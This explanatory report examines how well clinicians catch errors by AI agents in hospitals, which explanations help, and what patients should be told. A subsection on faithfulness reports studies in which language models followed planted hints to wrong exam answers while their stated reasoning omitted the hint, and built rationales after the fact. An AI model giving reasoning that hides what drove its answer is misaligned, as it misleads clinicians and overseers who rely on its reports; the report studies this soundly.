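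Reviewers have done better with some other kinds of draft. The review *For the record* cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to find, because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, physicians in a Stanford pilot reported omissions in 25% of the 100 AI summaries they assessed, but that figure includes only the omissions they noticed.

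### What experiments with planted errors can't show

Researchers plant errors because waiting for natural ones takes too long, but the resulting error rates are higher than any hospital would tolerate. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong, and physicians in the Lahore trial's second group faced errors in half of their cases. People who meet errors that often may become suspicious and catch more of them than they would in a clinic, where an agent might be right a hundred times in a row. But researchers may also choose unusually persuasive errors, so these experiments could overstate or understate how many errors clinicians miss in practice.

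A written case also limits how a careful doctor can catch the error. With a real patient, the doctor could repeat the examination, phone a relative or ask a colleague to look at the scan, but here the doctor can only reconsider the information on the page.

Participants in an experiment also know that their mistakes won't harm anyone, so they have less reason to check the AI's answers than a doctor treating a real patient. But they have no other patients waiting and know their answers will be scored, which could lead them to check more. Nobody can say in advance which of these influences is stronger.

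None of the experiments with planted errors tested an agent that had already carried out several steps. A radiologist who doubts a suggested category can look at the mammogram again, but a doctor reviewing an agent's discharge plan may have to find out which records it opened, what it asked the patient and whether it has already sent anything to the pharmacy. The experiments are good evidence that trained clinicians can follow wrong advice, but their percentages aren't a sound basis for predicting how many of a hospital agent's errors will reach patients.

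### How many errors get through

The number of errors that reach patients depends on both the agent and its reviewers:

Errors that get through = number of drafts × share that are wrong × (1 − share of errors caught)

Suppose a hospital can choose between two agents, each of which writes 1,000 drafts. The first, like the agent in the earlier discharge-plan example, is wrong in 5% of them, and reviewers catch 40% of its errors. The second is wrong in 1%, and reviewers catch 20% of its errors. Reviewers could plausibly catch a smaller share of the better agent's errors because people who rarely find mistakes may stop looking for them, and the mistakes that remain may be the hardest to see.

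| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 50 | 10 |
| Errors caught | 20 | 2 |
| Errors that get through | 30 | 8 |
| Drafts read for each error caught | 50 | 500 |

The second agent is safer even though reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. They would have to catch 84% of the first agent's errors, more than twice as many as they do now, to reduce the number missed to eight. If each draft takes two minutes to read, reviewing all 1,000 takes about 33 hours. That is one hour and 40 minutes per error caught for the first agent and almost 17 hours for the second.

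These percentages are invented, and a count of errors doesn't show how serious they are. Eight patients who go home with the wrong dose of a blood thinner are worse off than 30 whose summaries misspell the name of a clinic. A hospital would need to do the calculation separately for dangerous errors, which reviewers may catch more or less often than other errors.

### How the three views read these numbers

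Those who want a clinician to approve every consequential action can point to the errors that reviewers catch. If one of the second agent's two errors was a tenfold overdose for a child, most hospitals would consider 33 hours of reading worthwhile. They can also argue that clinicians can still exercise judgement when given wrong advice. Doctors in the emergency department removed most of the unsupported statements, and wrong estimates hardly affected senior residents in Turkey.

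Critics who think approval is not enough see the catch rate as the number to improve. Raising it from 40% to 80% for the first agent would reduce the errors that get through from 30 to 10. Based on the discharge trial, a hospital could start by setting the software to leave abbreviations as the doctor wrote them or to highlight each one it expands. The results for junior residents are also a reason not to leave the final check to the least experienced doctor on the ward.

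The calculation gives the most support to letting agents earn the right to act under audit. Without any review, ten of the second agent's errors would go through, still far fewer than the 30 that get past the first agent's reviewers. But the hospital would need a reliable error rate before removing the reviewer, and reviewers who miss errors make an agent look better than it is. If the hospital counted only the errors its reviewers caught, it would record an error rate of 0.2% for the second agent instead of 1%, and might let the agent act without review partly because reviewers had missed its errors.

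Judging AI drafts also requires knowing how many errors clinicians make when they write the documents themselves. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a study of 1,294 hospital stays in which 12 doctors assessed discharge summaries without knowing who or what had written them. The doctors approved 92% of the AI drafts with only minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians' summaries. This suggests that returning to human drafts wouldn't necessarily be safer. But the study measured what doctors were willing to approve, and they may have missed errors in both kinds of summary.

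### Measuring detection in live use

A study could settle the matter by measuring how often clinicians catch an agent's naturally occurring errors while treating real patients. The hospital would save every unedited draft and its final version. Soon after sign-off, independent experts would check a random sample of the unedited drafts against the health record and any recording of the visit. They would then check whether the clinician had corrected each error they found, and alert the ward at once if a dangerous one remained.

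*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) analyzed 62,811 pairs of AI-drafted and final note sections, selected from an initial 98,311. Clinicians had deleted about 216,000 sentences and inserted about 166,000. But edits alone don't show how many errors clinicians missed, because a doctor may delete a true sentence to shorten the note or leave a false one because it looks right. Yesil recommends comparing unedited drafts with final records to find the errors that remain.

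The study would have to be large. If 1% of drafts contained an error, the experts would need to check about 10,000 drafts to find 100 errors, enough to estimate a catch rate of 20% to within about eight percentage points. If 5% contained an error, 2,000 drafts would be enough. Checking 10,000 drafts at ten minutes each would take one expert almost 1,700 hours, and a second expert would need to check at least part of the sample, because experts miss errors too. To find omissions, the experts might also have to ask patients the questions the agent had failed to ask.

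Clinicians would have to know about the study, but not which drafts the experts would check, or they might read those more carefully than usual. The researchers would report results separately for each kind of error and level of harm, since an average could hide a difference as large as the one between invented statements and wrong abbreviations. They could also randomly give some wards twice as much time per draft. If clinicians there caught many more errors, hospitals would have good reason to pay for the extra time. Otherwise, the money might be better spent on testing and improving the agent.

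## Do explanations help clinicians judge an AI's output?

Hospitals could also try showing clinicians why an agent recommends something, to help them catch more errors. The FDA's exemption for decision-support software already depends on whether a professional can review the basis of a recommendation. But people use "explanation" to mean several different things, and a display that helps doctors accept good advice doesn't necessarily help them reject bad advice.

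### Five kinds of explanation

In an invented example, a 76-year-old woman takes apixaban, a blood thinner, because an irregular heartbeat puts her at risk of a stroke. An AI agent reviews her medicines and advises her doctor to stop the apixaban because she had a bleed in the brain in 2019. In fact, her sister had the bleed, and a hospital letter from that year mentions it under family history. If the doctor follows the advice, the woman loses her protection against stroke.

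The agent's software could support this advice in five ways.

| Explanation | What the doctor sees | Question it answers | What the doctor can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features or image regions | "Past brain bleed" and "age 76" marked as the most important inputs (on a scan, a coloured patch) | Which parts of the input had the most influence? | Whether those parts are relevant and whether anything important is missing |
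| Confidence figure | 92% | How likely is the advice to be right? | Nothing about this patient, but a hospital can check whether advice marked 92% is right 92% of the time |
| Written rationale | "A past brain bleed makes another more likely, which outweighs the protection against stroke" | What argument supports the advice? | Whether the medical argument is sound |
| Source link | A link from "brain bleed in 2019" to the hospital letter | Where does this fact come from? | Whether the letter supports the statement |
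| Log of steps | The agent opened the medication list and the letter, but not last month's cardiology note | What did the agent do? | Whether it missed a record, used old data or has already acted |

Only the source link leads the doctor directly to the mistake. The highlighted features and the rationale repeat the false fact, and she might stop checking because of the confidence figure. The rationale would be more useful than the link if the woman really had had a bleed but the agent had applied an outdated guideline, because the link would only confirm the bleed.

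Clinicians mostly want explanations of individual cases. According to the review *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, they ask which features mattered, how certain the output is and what similar cases looked like. But such explanations can fail to reveal a general fault. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of AI that assesses how far a cancer has spread, one display let radiologists verify each lesion and find local errors, but not evaluate the system's overall logic. A more abstract display could expose faults in that logic, but the radiologists found it hard to interpret.

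### What a useful explanation has to do

An explanation helps clinicians judge an AI's advice if it increases how often they reject wrong advice by more than it increases how often they reject right advice. Researchers therefore have to measure both rates, with and without the explanation.

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) gives this table a realistic starting point. In the study, 68 health professionals, mostly nurses, saw 21 fictional cases, each with an AI recommendation. They rejected 50% of the wrong recommendations and about 16% of the right ones. The study didn't compare explanations, so the changes in the table are invented.

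| Addition to the advice | Rejection of wrong advice | Rejection of right advice | Passes the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reassuring summary | 50% → 40% | 16% → 10% | No |
| A general warning that AI makes mistakes | 50% → 60% | 16% → 26% | No |
| A link to the fact that matters most | 50% → 70% | 16% → 18% | Yes |

Passing the test is necessary but not enough, because most of a good agent's advice is right. If 95 of 100 recommendations to stop a blood thinner are right, the link in the table leads doctors to reject one more wrong recommendation and about two more right ones. This does more good than harm only if wrongly stopping the drug is at least twice as harmful as wrongly continuing it.

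Some clinicians reject too much correct AI advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who were wrong at first switched to the AI's correct answer only 10% of the time. Those who were right at first kept their answer 86% of the time when the AI was wrong. Explanations could improve these clinicians' decisions a lot by making correct advice more convincing, even if the clinicians caught no more of the AI's errors.

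### Heatmaps and biased models

The best-known test of explanations in medicine used heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced a model. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes.

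Each clinician assessed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%.

| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Prediction only | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
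| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With heatmaps, clinicians recovered only about two of the 11 points they lost when using the biased model, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The true effect could plausibly range from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2. Even if they had recovered 7.2 points, clinicians would still have done worse than they did without AI.

The heatmaps contained clues to the models' bias. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes one model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs such as low bone density, which is common in old age but irrelevant to pneumonia. To use that clue, a doctor had to work out that colour over the bones meant the model was responding to age. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand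 what an explanation means.

Later research on explanations has produced mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding heatmaps raised it by less than one further percentage point, which was not significant. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies of how explanations affect clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. However, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites a study in which clinicians given explanations were better overall at accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones.

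### Written rationales

Language models can give written reasons for their advice, which a doctor may find easier to follow than a heatmap. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups and asked each to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and a scan. One group worked without AI. The other three groups received either GPT-4's answer with little or no explanation, a list of its five most likely diagnoses with brief justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

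| | Bare answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy (first choice) | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in percentage points | 5.0 (not significant) | 2.5 (not significant) | 12.2 |
| Followed right advice | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed wrong advice | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges separate cases in which the accompanying explanation was right from those in which it was wrong.

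Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians evaluate advice critically. Their figures support this when the reasoning is compared with a list of diagnoses, which may have made radiologists less likely to consider other diagnoses. But radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw only an answer. Most of the benefit seems to have come from correct advice, which these radiologists followed slightly more often and also received more often.

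The step-by-step format still did better in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the advice and explanation were right. But when the researchers looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. That comparison excluded many of the cases where AI support could have made the most difference, so it doesn't rule out a benefit.

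The radiologists may also have paid more attention to GPT-4's diagnosis than to its reasoning. When the diagnosis was right but the step-by-step reasoning was faulty, they still followed the diagnosis 94% of the time. This led them to correct answers, but it suggests that many of them missed or ignored the faults.

Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested a system that explains its predictions to kidney specialists and obstetricians. Their confidence rose significantly, but their accuracy did not. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), the AI's answer alone improved participants' accuracy, and adding explanations raised their confidence but did not improve their accuracy further. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites work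 by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree with an AI's diagnoses more often, even though the explanations contained errors.

More specific explanations may work better. In a question-answering task outside medicine, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations citing particular evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

### When a citation looks convincing

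A source link goes further by letting the doctor open the evidence. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied links to medical literature using CORA, an agent that searches medical texts, decides whether it has found enough, and searches again if necessary. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After each answer, they saw CORA's choice and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that choice, and could then change their own answer.

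Participants' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. When they disagreed with CORA, their response depended heavily on whether the citations looked convincing.

| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to the right answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
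| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

Accepting CORA's answer was usually sensible when the citation seemed to support it. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most physician raters saw a supportive citation, and on 65.8% of the others. But when a wrong answer seemed to have support, physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues point out that no source could truly have supported those wrong answers. A passage can discuss the right disease or drug without showing that the answer is correct.

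The agent that advised stopping apixaban could mislead the doctor in the same way by linking to a guideline about brain bleeds. The guideline would be genuine and relevant, but the doctor would have to read the hospital letter to find out who had the bleed.

The study can't prove that the citations caused these decisions. The physicians rated the support themselves, and a difficult question could make both a wrong answer and its citation look convincing. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, and the figures for wrong answers come from only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues suggest an experiment that would show right and wrong answers with passages that support them, passages that contradict them, passages that only share their topic, or no passages. A similar experiment could test links to patients' records, which may be easier to check than links to medical literature.

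### Confidence figures and logs

A confidence figure is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that advice marked 90% is right about 90% of the time. Many AI systems are poorly calibrated, and some express no doubt at all. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a radiologist complained that the software "will never say that it doesn't know". Even a calibrated figure describes accuracy across a group of cases, so the advice for a particular patient may still be wrong. If the agent has mistaken the sister's bleed for the patient's, it may be very confident because of that mistake.

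Only two of the studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* tested displays of the AI's certainty. In one, the display improved clinicians' diagnoses, but they did worse when it showed high certainty, possibly because of automation bias. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians checked areas of infection that an AI had outlined on spinal scans. When the display also showed where the AI was uncertain, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their average review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. The display may have directed them to the doubtful areas, but higher trust and faster review don't show that they caught more errors.

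*Just how sure are you?* (2026) proposes withholding recommendations whose confidence falls below a set threshold, so clinicians would get fewer but more reliable ones. That could save them work, but it wouldn't help them recognise a wrong recommendation that passed the threshold.

None of these trials tested whether a log of an agent's steps helps clinicians catch the agent's errors. The physicians who used CORA saw its citations but not its searches. The surrounding software keeps the log, so the log doesn't depend on the model's description of its own work. It could show that the agent never opened the cardiology note, but not why the agent gave so much weight to the letter.

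### Whether the stated reasoning produced the answer

A written rationale can be medically sound without describing what led the model to its answer. Researchers call a rationale that describes this **faithful**. Suppose the doctor's request includes the remark "I'm thinking of stopping her apixaban". The agent might agree because of that remark but give the brain bleed as its only reason. The doctor would then think she had an independent second opinion, although the agent had mostly repeated her own view.

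In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of influence in ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 medical exam questions. When they added a hint that a wrong option was correct, ChatGPT chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these tests, while the other two models' explanations almost never did. An explanation that leaves out the hint is misleading, even though a model might reasonably assume that the user knows the answer.

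In a second test, the researchers removed one step of the stated reasoning at a time and ran the question again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time, which they take as a sign that many steps didn't influence the answer. This evidence is weaker, because a sound argument can also lead to the same answer without one of its steps. A doctor with three good reasons to stop a drug would still stop it with only two. The models did well on a third test, in which a misleading pattern in the position of correct answers had little effect on their choices.

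Hospitals can't confirm that a model's explanation reflects how it reached its answer by checking that the answer is right or that several models agree. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found, using 150 medical exam questions, that models can give accurate, consistent answers that other models agree with, yet construct their reasoning afterwards. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) found that models reasoned inconsistently across similar cases. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) argues that evaluators have to intervene, for instance by removing part of the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes.

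A hospital could do something similar by deleting the brain bleed from a test copy of the woman's record. If the agent still recommended stopping apixaban, the bleed alone couldn't explain its advice.

Newer models, whose explanations may be more faithful, have replaced the three that Afolabi and colleagues tested. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which models designed to reason before answering gave substantially more faithful explanations than other models, but that comparison tested only one kind of hint on a general exam.

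An explanation that doesn't reflect how the agent reached its advice can still be useful if the doctor treats it as an argument to check. If the agent recommends stopping a drug because the patient had a bleed, she can look up whether the patient had one and consider whether it would justify stopping the drug. But she can't assume that the agent will apply the same reasoning to the next patient.

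### Proven reliability or reasons

Philosophers disagree about whether doctors need to understand how an AI system reaches its conclusions. Alex John London holds that proven reliability can justify using a system without that understanding, as do Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma. In *Artificial intelligence, epistemic authority, and emerging risks in veterinary clinical decision-making*, Eryol (2026) writes that Durán and Jongsma make trust in such a system conditional on validation and oversight. Medicine has precedents for relying on results in this way, such as aspirin, which doctors prescribed for about 70 years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain.

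Many doctors already judge AI mainly by its results. One doctor interviewed for *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* wanted to know how often the tool detects disease and how often it correctly rules disease out, as with any other test. In *Artificial Intelligence in Eating Disorder Treatment*, some focus group participants noted that clinicians can't always explain their own decisions either. Participants also thought a highly accurate output might sometimes be preferable even if nobody could explain it.

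Critics hold that medical authority requires reasons. Kerasidou and Kerasidou, as Eryol summarises their argument, warn against confusing an AI's performance with epistemic authority, which is roughly the standing to be believed on a subject. A strong argument for the critics is that reliability is measured across many cases, while a doctor has to decide about one patient. Suppose 97% of an agent's recommendations to stop blood thinners are right, but it wrongly recommends stopping them for a woman because of a bleed that her sister had. A doctor who knows only the 97% figure can't tell that the recommendation is wrong for her or give her a medical reason for stopping, although what patients need to be told is a separate question.

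Defenders of reliability can reply that reasons protect patients only if doctors can use them to recognise bad advice, and the trials offer limited evidence of that. An unfaithful rationale also doesn't give the reasons behind the output. The critics reasonably answer this last point by saying that the doctor needs a reason she herself can defend, whether or not it caused the AI's advice. But she has to check that reason before she can defend it, however persuasive it is.

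The two positions lead to different designs. A hospital that prioritised reliability would test the agent separately in each group of patients, show doctors its accuracy for patients like the one in front of them, and block its use outside the conditions it was tested in. It would leave out written explanations if trials showed they made wrong advice more persuasive. A hospital that prioritised reasons would require the agent to list the facts behind each recommendation, link each fact to the record, and present the strongest case against its advice. The doctor could then correct a false fact and ask the agent to reconsider.

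Hospitals could also match the explanation to the risk. *AI agents in Alzheimer’s disease management* cites a review that concluded that accurate but opaque systems are acceptable for low-risk screening, while high-risk interventions need a thorough justification. The article says clinicians don't need to follow every computational step and suggests holding AI to the standard of explanation expected of people. A nurse interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* saw less need for a complex explanation when software assigns a bed than when it helps diagnose pneumonia.

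Stopping a blood thinner can cause a stroke, and continuing it can cause a fatal bleed. A hospital therefore has good reason to require both evidence that the agent's advice on this decision is reliable and a direct link to the letter about the sister.

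## What do patients need to know and be able to challenge?

The woman who takes apixaban could recognise the agent's mistake without the hospital letter. She knows that her sister had the bleed, and she could say so once somebody told her why her doctor was considering stopping the drug. A confidence figure or a log of the agent's steps would help her much less.

Clinicians can often check an AI's explanation against the record when deciding whether to accept its advice. Patients, who have to decide whether to accept the clinician's advice, usually have neither medical training nor access to the system. They need to know that AI was involved, what it did and who checked its work. They also need to know what the reasons for the advice mean for them personally. For example, a woman who nursed her sister after a brain bleed may fear a bleed more than a stroke. Patients who disagree with the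 advice need a way to get a decision from a person.

Many patients don't know whether AI was involved in their care. In Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026), 16% of US adults said a health-care provider had ever used AI in their care, 37% thought none had, and 46% didn't know. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026) compares this with an American Medical Association survey in which 81% of physicians reported using AI in their practices. The gap is partly due to what each survey counted, because a practice may use AI only for paperwork or for some of its patients, and the 81% includes 9% who weren't sure which uses their practice had adopted.

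### Two messages about the same advice

Suppose the doctor has read the agent's advice to stop apixaban but hasn't opened the letter behind it. The clinic could send the woman this message:

> Our AI-assisted medication review recommends stopping apixaban (confidence: 92%). A doctor has reviewed this recommendation. Please stop taking the tablets today.

Every word could be true, and the message mentions both the AI and the doctor. But it gives her no reason that she could correct and no way to object. A better message would be longer:

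> Please keep taking your apixaban until we have spoken. An AI program read your records and suggested stopping it, because it found that you had a bleed in the brain in 2019. Is that right? Apixaban protects you against a stroke but makes any bleeding more dangerous, so a past bleed could change my advice. I have read the program's summary but not the hospital letter it relies on, and I will read that today. If you would like another doctor to decide, or a decision made without the AI, call the clinic and ask for Maria. Dr Lee

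The second message includes the one question that the patient can answer better than anyone else, and it describes how much the doctor has checked. A clinic couldn't write this much about every routine renewal, and patients probably wouldn't read it if it did, but stopping a blood thinner is serious enough to justify the extra minute.

### Reasons a doctor can give

In *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, Chan (2023) argues that doctors must be able to explain a diagnosis or recommendation to treat patients effectively and respect their dignity and autonomy. A patient may refuse to believe bad news for lack of information, and a doctor who can explain the diagnosis can remove some of that doubt. Reasons also help patients choose between treatments and continue treatment despite side effects. For example, an AI system's ranking of treatments may favour a longer life over less suffering,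 and a patient who doesn't know this can't say she would prefer the opposite.

In two situations, Chan would still let doctors use a system whose reasoning nobody can follow. One is when the doctor can confirm the result independently, as a writer can confirm a spellchecker's correction. The other is when the patient's situation is so dire that the possible benefit clearly outweighs the loss. Dr Lee's case falls under the first exception, provided she reads the letter.

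Alex John London, who defends relying on AI systems that have proven reliable, objects that doctors already prescribe lithium although nobody can fully explain why it works. But the doctor can tell the patient which illness lithium treats and how other patients have done on it. Doctors can sometimes give the same kind of reason when they use an opaque AI system. A doctor could say that the system finds 95 of every 100 cancers of a certain type and has marked a spot on this patient's scan. The main disagreement is over whether that counts as an explanation, because it gives the patient a reason to have a biopsy but doesn't tell her what is suspicious about the spot.

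Some patients would accept a result without knowing how it was reached. In *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence*, an interview study about heart care, one patient wasn't worried about how staff reached a result as long as somebody reported it. Liu and Liu cite two British citizens' juries, each with 18 members, that preferred accuracy to explainability in the health-care scenarios they considered.

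Salloch and Eriksen reply in *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* that such findings don't make explanation less important, because what counts as an explanation depends on who receives it. A patient may learn enough from hearing that the system looks for patterns, that experts labelled the examples it learned from, or that its designers set it to miss as few cases as possible.

### Patients as a check on the AI

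Salloch and Eriksen also want patients to help interpret the AI's output. They draw on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's reading of Kant to describe patients as "fellow workers" in reasoning, who contribute more than their preferences. A patient who asks why the doctor agrees with the AI makes the doctor state a reason. Research on accountability suggests that people reason more carefully when they know they must justify themselves but don't know which reasons they will have to give. Warning doctors about automation bias has had little success, so Salloch and Eriksen propose combining patients' questions with screens that show the relevant data beside the AI's advice.

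Patients also know facts about themselves that are recorded incorrectly. Some US software scores a patient's predicted risk of misusing opioids, and a doctor who believes the score over the patient may deny pain relief to someone who needs it. A doctor who asks for the patient's account has a chance to notice the mistake.

Many patients are too ill, frightened or confused to question anyone, which limits the proposal. Salloch and Eriksen answer that the method should vary with the patient and the setting, and that inviting patients to reason doesn't make them liable for the outcome. They don't report a trial of whether patients' questions reduce automation bias. A doctor under pressure could repeat the AI's written rationale, which would satisfy the patient without making the doctor think again. Questions about facts, such as who had the bleed, are harder to answer that way.

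### Rights to know, refuse and contest

Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, proposes three rights for patients. The first is to know where AI enters their care, what it can influence and which decisions people still control. The second is to choose whether AI is involved, where feasible, and to contest its recommendations. The third is to have a clinician meaningfully involved who can understand the decision, intervene and reverse it.

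Yu points out that a right to refuse is meaningful only if the patient has a reasonable alternative. Suppose the woman on lisinopril has ten days of tablets left and doesn't want an agent to handle her renewal. If the clinic's next appointment with a doctor is in seven weeks, refusing the agent means going without her medicine for almost six weeks. Few people would refuse under those conditions. A pharmacist who could call her within two days would give her a reasonable alternative.

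This need not take much staff time if few patients refuse. In a clinic with 1,000 renewals a month, a 5% refusal rate would mean 50 cases, or a little over eight hours of work at ten minutes each. A village clinic without a doctor would need someone to handle these cases remotely.

Liu and Liu distinguish between contesting a decision and avoiding the AI. A patient may be able to decline an AI tool during a visit while another system still decides her place in the referral queue. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (2026) proposes less than Yu does. It would require doctors to tell patients when AI plays a meaningful part in a diagnosis or treatment decision, much as courts already treat a trainee's involvement or a change of surgeon as relevant. That rule would be easier to adopt, but a patient who objected to the AI could neither veto its use nor choose a human-only route.

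Yu accepts that the rights need exceptions. In an emergency, a long explanation could delay treatment, and an unconscious patient can't choose. Relatives deciding on a patient's behalf may disagree about AI. People with little experience of digital services may find their rights hardest to use, so a clinic should record which patients request a human review.

### How disclosure changes trust

Most people say they want to be told when AI is used in their care. In the Pew survey, 72% called it extremely or very important that providers disclose their use of AI, and 81% wanted disclosure when AI helps make a diagnosis, according to Becker's *Patients want a say over AI in their care*. Fierce Healthcare's *53% of US adults feel they have no say* adds that 63% wanted more say over whether AI is used.

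Experiments show that disclosing AI use can lower trust, though usually by a small amount. For *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (2025), Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues showed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke replies to invented patient messages. They independently varied who wrote each reply and whom the label named as its author. Readers preferred the AI's replies by 0.30 points on a five-point satisfaction scale. But regardless of who wrote the reply, a label naming AI lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a label naming a human, and by 0.09 compared with no label. When the label named AI, 78% were satisfied, compared with 82% when it named a human and 81% when there was no label. The effect was no larger for messages about a possible cancer than for those about a routine refill.

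How a doctor uses AI may affect patients' trust more than whether the doctor uses it at all. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked members of the German public to imagine being the patient in four eye consultations. In the first experiment, with 489 people, average trust in the decisions was 5.28 out of 7 without AI, 5.37 when AI highlighted features of the images and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. The second experiment, with 570 people, varied whether the doctor made a judgement before looking at the AI's output.

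| How the doctor used AI | Trust in the decision (1–7) | Willingness to follow the advice (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.17 | 5.54 |
| AI highlights, seen with the images | 5.51 | 5.89 |
| AI highlights, seen after the doctor's own judgement | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| AI diagnosis, seen with the images | 4.87 | 5.38 |
| AI diagnosis, seen after the doctor's own judgement | 5.35 | 5.67 |

Participants' trust fell only when the doctor saw the AI's diagnosis from the start. Many worried that the suggestion would sway the doctor, a reasonable description of automation bias. An agent that gives the doctor a finished draft also shows its suggestion from the start, which is the arrangement participants trusted least.

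The German participants' willingness to follow the advice changed less than their trust did, and it wasn't significantly lower with an AI diagnosis than with no AI. Patients in the Boston AMIE study were also more willing to use the system again than to call it trustworthy. But the German participants were about 25 years old on average, and every fictional consultation ended with a worrying result that called for action, so they may have been inclined to follow the advice anyway.

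### Disclosure laws now in force

The California Legislature's *AB 3030* (2024) deals most directly with AI-written clinical messages. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *California turns to the use of AI in healthcare* (2025) explains that since 1 January 2025, clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that use generative AI to send patients clinical information have had to include a disclaimer that AI generated the message and clear instructions for reaching a human. The law doesn't cover messages about appointments, billing or other office matters, according to Inside Privacy's *California enacts health AI bill and protections for neural data*. It also exempts any message that a licensed or certified health-care provider has read and reviewed.

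Texas has a disclosure rule that isn't specific to messages. According to AGG's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients*, since 1 January 2026 providers have had to tell patients clearly, when they first provide care, that they use AI in diagnosis or treatment, with limited exceptions for emergencies. A notice at a first visit could satisfy a patient's general right to know but still leave her unaware, months later, that AI wrote a particular message.

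Other states regulate narrower uses. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) lists new laws in Louisiana and Rhode Island that make providers tell patients when AI records or documents a visit, and laws in Maine and Colorado that require consent before AI records or transcribes a therapy session. Colorado narrowed its general AI law in May, and the law now exempts most health-care providers.

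Patients' right to reach a person is even weaker. California's AB 1609, signed in September 2026 but not yet in force, will require large businesses to try to connect customers using a chatbot to a human within 15 minutes of a request during business hours. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) reports that the law exempts hospitals' communications about care.

### What "reviewed by a doctor" promises

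Under California's exemption, patients must be told about the AI only if no clinician has checked the message. That makes sense if the review is thorough. But the physicians who reviewed g-AMIE's messages often failed to edit them appropriately, and a doctor who skims a draft may still consider it reviewed.

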